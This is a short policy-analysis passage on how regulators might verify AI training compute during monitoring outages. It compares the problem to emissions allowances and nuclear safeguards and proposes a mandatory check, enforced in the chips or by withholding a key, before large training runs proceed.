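The method fails when a single training run can cause the harm. Overestimating SO2 protects the air because the plant has to surrender extra allowances, which nobody can then use to pollute, but overestimating a training run's compute does not remove the model. The regulator might also penalize an honest operator for a model that didn't exist, because after 28 hours without data it would have to presume that the cluster had passed 10^25 operations.

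Nuclear material is a closer comparison, since a diversion may also be impossible to reverse. But inspectors who regain access can weigh the remaining uranium and work out how much is missing. An idle accelerator looks the same whether it spent the previous week on a forbidden run or on customer requests, unless a protected counter recorded the work. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing for inspectors to find.

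The check before a canister is welded shut is therefore a better model for AI clusters than the IAEA's general rule. A regulator could let ordinary work continue during an outage but require a completed check before a training run passes a set number of operations. Enforcing the pause would require either building it into the chips or withholding a key they need to run.
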